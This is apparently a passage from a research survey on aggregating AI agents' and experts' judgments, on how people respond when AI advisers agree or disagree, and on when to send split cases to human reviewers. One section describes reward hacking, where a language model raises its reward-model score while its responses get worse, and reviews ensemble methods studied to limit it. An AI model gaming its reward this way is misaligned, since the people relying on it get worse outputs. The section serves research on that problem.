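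*Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) offers a compromise that judges each option under the least favorable weights allowed for the experts. If each expert has a single forecast and only one set of weights is allowed, the result is a linear pool. If every set of weights is allowed, the least favorable forecast decides. Suppose each of five agents must have a weight between 0.1 and 0.3. The hostile agent can then lower Supplier X's probability only to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and Supplier X still wins. In Panel B, the lowest possible average is 0.45, so the buyer still declines the bet. These limits prevent one extreme agent from overruling four confident ones, while still letting two dissenters stop the bet. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke, 2012) applies a related approach to research funding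 when experts disagree about a technology's potential.

### Ensembles of reward models

Pessimism is easier to justify when a system searches for options with high scores, because the search also finds options whose scores are too high. This happens when developers train a language model using a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. Training for a higher score improves the responses at first, but past a certain point the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

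In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the last two methods showed no overoptimization. The mean showed overoptimization once they mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

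With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect the three rules through one formula:

score = −β × ln((1/n) × Σ e^(−r_i / β))

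Here r_i is the score from model i, and a smaller β means more caution. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β approaches zero. The variance penalty approximates it in between. Suppose eight models out of ten give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it 0:

| β | Formula | Mean minus variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
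| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

A strong variance penalty pushes the combined score below every individual model's score, and nothing in the ensemble justifies a result that low. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the estimate's relative error is about 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few models aren't enough to estimate the finer details of the distribution well either.

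*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results from experiments with human preference data. Using the lowest score generally did worse than other ways of combining scores, while the mean was usually best or close to it. The choice of models mattered more than the rule for combining them. In one summarisation test, responses picked by a single reward model beat the original language model's output 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with the mean of five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90 percent with the mean of five pretrained separately.

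The ensembles still rewarded several undesirable changes. About half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so there would have been little disagreement to act on by taking the minimum score or penalising variance.

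*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had four models judge solutions to mathematics problems and used the average of their judgments as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, even though the models came from different families.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging n reward models shrinks the effect of their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the trained language model converges on behaviour that suits the biased reward.

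Evaluators can disagree more when their average is more accurate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each evaluator's error into a shared part and an individual part. Suppose five evaluators have independent errors with a variance of 1 and no shared error. Their disagreement, measured as variance, averages 0.8, but the error of their mean has a variance of only 0.2. If the whole error is shared instead, they never disagree, and the error of their mean has a variance of 1. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from scores alone, because it looks exactly like a real difference in quality. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as verified answers.

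They also compared the rules in a small test, where five evaluators chose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the minimum and the variance penalty each did so for 13. Only 3 percent of the candidate answers were correct, so the test could hardly have distinguished between the rules.

Researchers continue to develop worst-case methods. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest score in an ensemble to a training method that doesn't need a separate reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the worst case over reward functions that have a given degree of correlation with the one used in training, rather than only over an ensemble's members. This might cover mistakes that every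 member of an ensemble shares, but someone has to choose the degree of correlation.

### When people have different stakes or values

People with different stakes can use the same pooled probability, as long as each applies it to their own gains and losses. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) gives this as a reason to report probabilities, with the example of a scientist who measures the strength of steel without knowing what decisions others will base on the result. A "yes" from a majority vote is less useful because it doesn't show whether the probability is high enough for a particular person to act.

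Even a correct probability doesn't show who should investigate further. Suppose three buyers each win 1 if the delivery is on time but lose different amounts if it is late:

| Loss if late | Bet is worth taking above | Decision at 0.60 | Value of the check on Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | take | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | take | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.75 | decline | 0.36 |

All three buyers can make the right immediate decision from the 0.60 figure alone, but they need to know about the split to see that the check is worthless to the first buyer and most valuable to the third.

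Averaging is harder to defend when the numbers represent what people want. Suppose a policy is certain to give three people a gain of 1 and two people a loss of 1. The average is 0.2, the same as the expected value of a bet with a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1. But learning more facts can't improve on the policy's average, because nobody is mistaken. Whether the gain to three people justifies the loss to two is a question of fairness.

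Reward models can hide conflicts between users' preferences. According to Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. They simulate this disagreement by mislabelling comparisons at random, which treats it as noise, but some of it reflects different preferences. If 60 percent of users want brief answers and 40 percent want detailed ones, a reward model trained on everyone's labels will tend to favour brief answers for all of them. Every model in an ensemble trained on those labels will probably do the same.

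*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) analyses a way to combine the preferences of people who differ in both values and beliefs. The method takes a weighted average of their utilities and, separately, forms a set of weighted averages of their probabilities. It then applies the maxmin rule, which chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest.

People can vote the same way because they disagree about what will happen. Suppose two business partners are considering a contract under which the second pays the first $1 if a delivery is on time, and the first pays the second $1 if it is late. The first partner thinks the chance of an on-time delivery is 0.9, and the second thinks it is 0.1. Each expects to gain $0.80, so both vote for the contract, even though it only moves money between them. Agents that represent different interests could produce the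 same kind of unanimous vote, so a system should record their probabilities and how they value each outcome, as well as what they recommend.

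## What people do when they see that the agents disagree

Disagreement among agents can show that a case deserves another look, but the person who sees it still has to respond sensibly. Someone who sees a three-to-two split may study the case more closely and catch a mistake. They may also lose faith in the system and reject a correct answer, or follow the majority as they would have anyway. Several experiments since 2023 have tested how people respond, mostly with online participants and short tasks.

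### Trust, reliance and telling right advice from wrong

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with the advice. The two can differ, since someone can call an AI untrustworthy and still copy its answer when unsure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. People fall short of this when they follow incorrect advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance).

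A display can raise accuracy without making people better at spotting an AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 75 of 100 cases, and a person follows its advice 70 percent of the time when it is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. The person gets 52.5 + 10 = 62.5 cases right. If a new display makes the person follow advice ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, the total rises to 60 + 7.5 = 67.5. With an AI that is right on only 25 cases, the same display would lower the total from 47.5 to 42.5.

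A useful measure is therefore the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In this example, the gap is ten points both before and after the change.

### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from AI advisers. In the main study, 260 of them saw one, three or five advisers, and each person predicted one of three things from a short profile: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

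Each person judged 50 cases. They answered alone, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, and each was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases. GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Without advice, participants were right about 64 percent of the time.

People were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 70.6 percent with one adviser and 73.7 percent with three, and median accuracy on the dating task was 64 percent with one and 68 percent with three. Panel size had no significant effect on the recidivism task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). With about 30 people in each group, these results are weak evidence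 that five advisers are worse than three.

Three advisers probably help because the majority is right more often than one adviser and people follow it about as readily, not because people judge the advice better. When participants on the income task had first disagreed with a single adviser, they switched to its answer 59 percent of the time if it was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. With three advisers, they switched to the majority's answer 65 percent of the time if it was right and 62 percent if it was wrong, so the gap shrank from 8 points to 3. The gap grew, however, by 2 points on the recidivism task and 8 on the dating task.

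Unanimity persuaded people even when the advisers were wrong. When all three advisers gave the wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one switched 79 percent of the time on income, 58 percent on recidivism and 68 percent on dating. When one adviser dissented, they switched only 40, 25 and 35 percent of the time. But a dissenter also made people less likely to correct their own mistakes. Participants who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90, 54 and 59 percent of the time when the advisers were unanimous, and 46, 31 and 37 percent of the time when one dissented.

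The results for five advisers show a similar pattern. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Vote | Switched to the majority when it was right | Switched to the majority when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 to 0 | 99% | 80% |
| Income | 4 to 1 | 80% | 49% |
| Income | 3 to 2 | 31% | 32% |
| Recidivism | 5 to 0 | 68% | 42% |
| Recidivism | 4 to 1 | 35% | 50% |
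| Recidivism | 3 to 2 | 22% | 16% |
| Dating | 5 to 0 | 63% | 56% |
| Dating | 4 to 1 | 43% | 38% |
| Dating | 3 to 2 | 24% | 33% |

Participants' behaviour varied a great deal, so differences of 10 or 20 points can easily be due to chance. But people clearly switched less as the vote got closer, and at 3 to 2 they followed the majority about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenter relieves the pressure to conform, while a 3-to-2 split confuses people. On all three tasks, participants were more accurate after seeing a 4-to-1 vote than before. After a 3-to-2 vote, their accuracy didn't change significantly, and their confidence fell on the income and recidivism tasks.

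The dissent may not have caused the improvement, though, because the researchers did not assign votes to cases at random. A panel tends to split evenly on hard cases, where its majority is less reliable, so advice with a 3-to-2 vote may have been of little help however clearly people thought about it. On the recidivism task, participants who had first disagreed with the majority ended up right 67 percent of the time after a unanimous vote and only 37 percent after a 4-to-1 vote. To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers would have to show different people the same case with different votes.

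Sasahara and colleagues point out that people can also be right to switch less often after a close vote, because a narrow margin is weaker evidence that the majority is right.

Participants' questionnaire answers showed little of this. On a scale from 0 to 6, every group rated the pressure they felt from the AI between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, including the groups that often gave up right answers when the advisers were unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether how often people switched was correlated with how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was. Three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a follow-up with 88 other participants, giving three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

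### When agreement says nothing about accuracy

In most studies, unanimous advice is right more often, so it is sensible for people to follow it more readily. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, made agreement unrelated to accuracy. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from the photographs, from the specifications and from both together. The assessment based on both was the AI's overall advice.

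The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right on 75 percent of them, whether the first two assessments agreed or disagreed. Three car experts had set the right answers. Half the participants saw only the overall advice, and half also saw the separate assessments. The advice was no more accurate when the assessments agreed, so if participants were more willing to follow it then, seeing the agreement must have been the reason.

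| | Overall advice only | With separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, all cars | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice, all cars | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Followed right advice, assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Overrode wrong advice, assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Followed right advice, assessments disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, assessments disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

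When people saw that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement made almost no difference. Across all cars, showing the separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and even this gain depended on the AI being right most of the time. On the cars where the assessments agreed, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time.

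The participants' reliance on agreement is understandable. Agreement is usually a good sign, nobody told them that it wasn't one here, and they received no feedback from which to learn this. The experiment shows that people will use agreement as a cue without evidence that it is informative, but it can't show whether they would learn to treat disagreement as a warning if it did predict errors.

The separate assessments also differ from a panel's votes. Agents on a panel usually see the same information, and an aggregation rule combines their answers. Here, one model gave every assessment, the first two assessments used different information, and the overall advice came from a third call that used all of it. When the first two assessments conflict on a question with only two answers, one of them must match the overall advice, so the person sees something closer to two against one than to an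 even split. The photo assessments also tended to favour "reasonable", which may have made their disagreement with the specification assessments less alarming. A panel of five agents that split 3 to 2 might provoke a stronger reaction.

### Second opinions

Earlier experiments found almost the opposite pattern. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the AI's answer and others also saw a second opinion from another crowd worker. When the second opinion contradicted the AI, people relied on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not increase their reliance on it.

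Lu and colleagues divided the second opinions into three groups by how often they agreed with the AI. With the group that agreed most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore widened by 6 points, but accuracy didn't improve, because the AI was right on three quarters of the reviews. The fall in over-reliance added 3 points to overall accuracy, while the rise in under-reliance took away about 4.6. The second opinions would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right on fewer than about two thirds of the reviews.

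The quality of the second opinions also matters. Judging from their rates of agreement with the AI, the group that agreed most often was right about 72 percent of the time, the middle group 52 percent and the group that agreed least often 42 percent. Many people were therefore reading second opinions no better than a coin flip, which were unlikely to make them more accurate.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the same opinions came from another AI. The stated source made no significant difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

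The third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request a second opinion. Most never did. The 31 people who requested at least one opinion from the most accurate group over-relied on the AI less than similar people who didn't have the option (47 percent compared with 61 percent), without a significant increase in under-reliance. This result is encouraging, but the comparison is small and relies on statistical matching, since people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance still rose.

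People may have responded to disagreement here but not in the car study because the second opinion came from a separate adviser, while the car assessments looked like parts of one system. The tasks and displays also differed, so other explanations are possible.

People may do better with conflicting advisers if they can learn each one's strengths. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on a first answer, read both AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have given 59.4 percent, and picking a correct AI whenever there was one would have given 77.6 percent.

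Players switched 82 percent of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer and 45 percent when the AIs disagreed. Agreement deserved more weight here than in the car study because quiz questions have many possible wrong answers, so two AIs that give the same answer are less likely to have made the same mistake. When players said they were following the AIs' agreement, their final answer was always right.

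Partial agreement was more dangerous. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5 percent of the time. The AI that agreed with the team seemed to confirm what they already believed.

Over the tournament, the teams got better at choosing between conflicting AIs, picking the right one in 75.0 percent of disagreements, up from 27.1 percent. This is the best sign in these studies that people can learn to use disagreement well, but Gor and colleagues didn't run a controlled experiment. The question themes changed between rounds, and teams chose new AI teammates during the tournament, so learning may explain only part of the improvement.

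*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some further evidence that feedback helps. People who learned the right answers to science questions partly adjusted their trust to how reliable a language model had been, but they were poor at telling whether an unreliable model was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. The experiment used a single adviser, so it doesn't show how well people keep track of the reliability of several advisers at once.

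### Votes and reasons

Readers can see from a vote count how many agents disagree, but they need the minority's reasons to check whether it might be right. A buyer who reads only that two of five agents expect a late delivery has to guess whether those two know anything. If the report adds that they expect it because the port workers are on strike, the buyer can call the port to check.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested something close to this. They asked 178 people to decide whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, which were wrong on 8 of the reviews. One group saw only the predictions, and a second also saw the words that supported them. A third group saw all of this, plus another model's opposite predictions and the words that supported those. A fourth saw evidence for both sides, all from the first model.

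People who saw a dissenting model followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw a single explanation. They also followed them less often than people who saw both sides of one model's evidence, so the effect doesn't come only from having more to read. They reported the least trust in the AI, and in this study reported trust and measured reliance were correlated. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

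Reingold and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a sign that people didn't simply start rejecting correct predictions too. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If people had followed the first model 15 percentage points less often on every kind of review, their overall accuracy would have risen 6 points from the 8 reviews where the model was wrong and fallen 9 points from the 12 where it was right, a net loss of 3 points. A comparison between groups of about 45 people could easily miss a loss of that size.

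The study also can't separate the effect of the second model's explanation from the effect of its prediction, because nobody saw the prediction alone. Just knowing that another model disagreed might have had the same effect. The explanations were only highlighted words, which are hard to check when the task is to spot a fake review.

Later studies suggest that reasons help most when people can check them against something. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies. In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. One team correctly chose the less confident of two AIs because its explanation quoted the question.

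Gor and colleagues also found that players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or wording similar to the question's. But an explanation's understanding of the question and coherent reasoning better predicted whether the answer was right. An AI could therefore gain players' trust by repeating a question's words without understanding the question.

In the car study, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but didn't help them catch wrong advice. Each explanation supported its own assessment, and none covered why the photographs and the specifications led to different assessments. Someone who reads that "the paintwork looks good" and "the mileage is high for the price" still has to work out which matters more. A display for a panel would probably be more useful if it identified the point on which the agents disagree. DiscoUQ's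 ratings of the agents' evidence might help with this. None of these experiments compared such a display with a plain vote count.

### Conflict is less welcome than shared uncertainty

People disliked conflicting advice long before it came from AI. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), the psychologist Michael Smithson compared the uncertainty people face when two sources give the same vague message with the uncertainty they face when two sources give precise messages that contradict each other. For example, two forecasters might both say that the chance of an on-time delivery is between 20 and 80 percent, or one might say 20 percent and the other 80.

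Smithson found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed over two sources that conflicted, even when both pairs gave equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. The preference was strong when the outcome at stake was good, but people were almost evenly divided when it was bad.

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, also found that people treat conflicting judgments differently from equivalent vague ones. Participants gave extra weight to sources that expressed certainty. This could mislead readers of predictions from language models, which are often overconfident. If one agent gives a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.4, a reader may lean towards the first because it sounds certain, whether or not it has a better record.

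The results described above fit fairly well with these experiments, which did not involve AI panels. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became less confident after some close votes, and Reingold and colleagues' participants trusted the AI least when another model contradicted it. Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier work on advice, in which people became less confident as their advisers' opinions grew further apart.

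A designer could make a split easier to accept by presenting it as shared uncertainty. Panel B's forecasts of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 could become "the agents put the chance between 10 and 90 percent". Smithson's results suggest that many people would find this more credible than five conflicting numbers. The range would also hide that no agent's forecast is near the middle, and the buyer would lose the reason to find out what information led two agents to forecast so low.

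### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also be too impressed by agreement because they don't notice that the sources depend on each other. Economists call this correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate a number from several reports. Some reports combined new information with a figure that participants had already seen, and many participants took a plain average, which counted that figure more than once.

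Averaging reports that share an estimate can produce a large error. In a made-up example, four sources have estimates of 100, 20, 30 and 10, which average 40. A person sees the first estimate directly, but the other three sources report 60, 65 and 55 because each averages its own estimate with the first. If the person averages the four reports, they get 70 instead of 40. Someone who knows how the reports were produced can recover the original estimates (for example, 2 × 60 − 100 = 20), but few readers of an AI panel's votes could do anything similar.

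Telling people about the problem may not solve it. According to Mishra and colleagues, *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people could treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which individuals and small groups often made the same mistake with potentially misleading signals.

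This mistake is easy to make with AI panels. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes, but someone who reads "nine out of nine models agree" on a screen may count nine votes. The assessments in the car study all came from one model. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken them for independent confirmation, though their experiment didn't test that explanation against others. A future experiment could vary whether the agreeing advisers share a model and tell participants which ones do.

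### What to put on the screen

Readers who see only a vote count have to work out for themselves how reliable the vote is. The display could also show how often similar majorities have been right, so readers wouldn't need to know how many independent votes the panel is equivalent to. When the panel is unanimous, this might make people less inclined to treat agreement as proof.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Mishra and colleagues cite experiments with single AI systems in which people got better at judging advice when they saw how likely it was to be right or how uncertain the system was. None of the studies described here tested labeling a panel's votes with past accuracy.

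Sasahara and colleagues propose an experiment that would come close. It would compare three displays:

- each agent's answer on its own;
- the answers with the vote margin and an estimated confidence;
- one reconciled answer with an estimated confidence, and the whole panel available to anyone who wants to see it.

Each display would also explain how often a panel of this size and accuracy should split, so that people don't mistake ordinary disagreement for a fault. No one has tested this comparison or the assumption behind it, that under-reliance never falls as people see more dissent.

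Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would remove the persuasive effect of agreement while keeping conflict as a possible warning. They haven't tested the idea, and regular users may work out that a missing warning means the agents agree. They also suggest telling users why the assessments conflict and whether conflict predicts errors. They haven't tested this either, and developers could follow the second part only after checking whether conflict predicts errors in their system.

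Tsuchiya and Baba propose arranging the advisers' reasons so that people can compare them, or having the AIs debate first and showing people a summary. They acknowledge that filtering out too much disagreement could increase over-reliance. Debate could also lead a correct minority to give in before anyone sees its answer. A safer version would collect the agents' answers before the debate and quote the strongest reason on each side, but this also needs testing.

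Lu and colleagues tested showing second opinions on request in their third experiment. This approach suits users who have some idea of when the AI is likely to be wrong. But participants who used the option asked for second opinions only slightly more often when the AI was wrong, and that difference could be due to chance. Users who are confident but mistaken may also never ask for a second opinion.

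Another option is to have a person judge the case without seeing any advice, while an AI judges it separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compares this with the usual arrangement, where a person sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether to accept it. Separate judgment did better in all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation.

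Part of that advantage may come from the second person's work, and the method used one AI judgment instead of a panel. But the method addresses a problem that asking people to answer first does not solve. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants and the quiz teams all committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and unanimous advisers could still persuade them to abandon a correct one.

Sasahara and colleagues would present a single reconciled answer unless a minority of agents flags a potentially serious risk, in which case they would show that warning too. For example, if four agents classify a scan as normal and one flags a possible tumour, the doctor would see both the all-clear and the warning. This proposal is also untested. Its value would depend on how often such warnings are right, because a doctor who sees too many false alarms may stop reading them.

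## When sending split cases to a human reduces errors

A system can also give the panel's answer when the agents agree and pass the case to a human when they split. This reduces errors only if the human does better than the panel on the split cases, and it is worth doing only if avoiding those errors matters more than the reviewer's time.

### The rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs L and a review costs c. On cases of a certain kind, the panel is wrong with probability e_P and the human with probability e_H. The expected loss is L × e_P if the system gives the panel's answer and L × e_H + c if a human decides. Escalation therefore pays when

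L × (e_P − e_H) > c

If an error costs $400 and a review costs $20, sending a case to a human saves money on average only when the human's error rate is more than five percentage points below the panel's. In general, the system should escalate when the panel's chance of being right is below 1 − e_H − c/L, where e_H is the human's error rate, c is the cost of a review, and L is the cost of an error.

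Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to refuse some of its inputs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises Chow's rule as abstaining when the expected loss from an error exceeds a fixed cost of abstaining. This is the same as the rule above with e_H = 0, since it leaves out the human's errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the matching threshold for language models, 1 − c/L. If the loss from an error is four times the cost of a review, the model should act alone only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. If the human errs on 10 percent of such cases, the threshold falls to 65 percent.

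Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, account for the human's errors in an approach they call learning to defer. They prove that it reduces to the older approach when the human's expected loss is the same on every case. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when reviews are free, deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right minimizes errors. They train the model and the deferral rule together, so that a model of limited capacity can focus on cases where the expert is weak.

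Some practical systems still assume a perfect reviewer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a cost-based rule to content moderation. It prices a review at the reviewer's hourly pay times the hours spent, but counts every wrong prediction that reaches a reviewer as an error caught. When a team can't put a price on an error, it can set a limit on wrong actions instead. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for panels of language models.

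### A thousand cases

Suppose a panel answers 1,000 questions. It is unanimous on 800 and wrong on 4 percent of those. It splits on the other 200, and the majority is wrong on 30 percent of those. That makes 32 + 60 = 92 errors. If a human decides the split cases and errs on 20 percent of them, the 60 errors become 40 and the total falls to 72. The 200 reviews prevent 20 errors, so they are worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth more than the effort of ten reviews.

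| Human's error rate on split cases | Total errors | Errors prevented | Reviews per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 60 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 52 | 40 | 5 |
| 20% | 72 | 20 | 10 |
| 28% | 88 | 4 | 50 |
| 35% | 102 | −10 | – |

Even a perfect reviewer leaves 32 errors, because nobody looks at the unanimous answers.

The figure for all splits can obscure which kinds of split benefit from review. Suppose 120 of the 200 votes were 4 to 1, and the majority was wrong in 24 of them, while 80 were 3 to 2, and the majority was wrong in 36. A human who errs on 20 percent of both kinds prevents no errors on the 4-to-1 votes and 20 on the 3-to-2 votes. Reviewing only the 3-to-2 votes would prevent the same 20 errors with 80 reviews, so it would be justified if preventing one error is worth at least four reviews. The rule works best when applied to the narrowest groups of cases that the team's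 records allow.

### Disagreement has to predict error

In Kohli's panel of nine models, the majority was wrong about four times as often when the vote was split as when it was unanimous, so a split was a useful warning. But splits are not always a useful warning. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers per question from small Qwen models and measured how many gave the most common answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy generally rose with agreement. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched, and even then the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent.

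A team that escalated only split cases on those medical questions would miss many errors. If preventing one error is worth four reviews and the expert is always right, the smaller model's unanimous answers also need review, because their 68 percent accuracy is below the 75 percent threshold.

Accuracy may also depend on which answer wins. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. For example, when a panel of agents reads scans, a human might need to review every split vote that ends in an all-clear, but only the close votes that end in a referral.

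### The human has to do better on the split cases

A person's overall error rate can be a misleading guide to whether they should review the split cases. Suppose a reviewer errs on 3 percent of the 800 unanimous cases and 32 percent of the 200 split ones. This reviewer would make 88 errors across all the cases, compared with the panel's 92, but giving them only the split cases would raise the total to 96. Another reviewer, who errs on 8 percent of the unanimous cases and 20 percent of the split ones, would make 104 errors across all the cases, but giving them only the split cases would cut the total to 72.

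Madras and colleagues simulated the second situation with data on whether defendants reoffend. Their stand-in for a human had information that the model lacked, but they reversed 30 percent of the stand-in's predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The best combination of the two still outperformed either one alone, because the model learned to defer more often on older defendants.

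Cases that divide the agents are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used an ensemble to detect animals in wildlife camera photographs and deferred images with scores in an uncertain range. Individual volunteers who had labelled the full collection were right about 96 percent of the time. When 198 online participants judged a sample of deferred images without any message from the AI, they were right 58.4 percent of the time. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants were different people and the researchers had chosen the sample so that the model was right on exactly half of it. But the model was right on 57.7 percent of all the images it deferred, so reviewers like these might have improved accuracy very little.

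The participants were also less accurate on the images that the model got wrong. They were right on 50.5 percent of those, compared with 66.3 percent of the images that the model classified correctly. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a similar overlap in breast screening, where lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. It proposes an audit that records clinician and model errors on the same cases.

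Such an audit would count the cases where the human is right and the AI wrong, which *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the opportunity, and the cases where the human is wrong and the AI right, which it calls the risk. Subtracting the risk count from the opportunity count gives the net number of errors prevented. In the worked example, the reviewer with a 20 percent error rate might correct 35 of the panel's 60 errors and introduce 15 new ones, for a net gain of 20. With 200 cases, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The reviewer with a 28 percent error rate might correct 29 errors and introduce 25, and 200 cases would be too few to tell whether that reviewer helps at all.

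*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few cases where humans could correct an AI's error, so identifying those cases is more important than sending many.

### The reviewer needs separate information and a free judgment

A reviewer who only reads the five agents' answers adds little more than a sixth agent would. Reviewers can help more when they can get information the agents lack. For example, a buyer waiting for a delivery can phone the supplier, and a doctor can examine the patient. Mozannar and Sontag note that an expert may also have information that privacy rules keep from the model.

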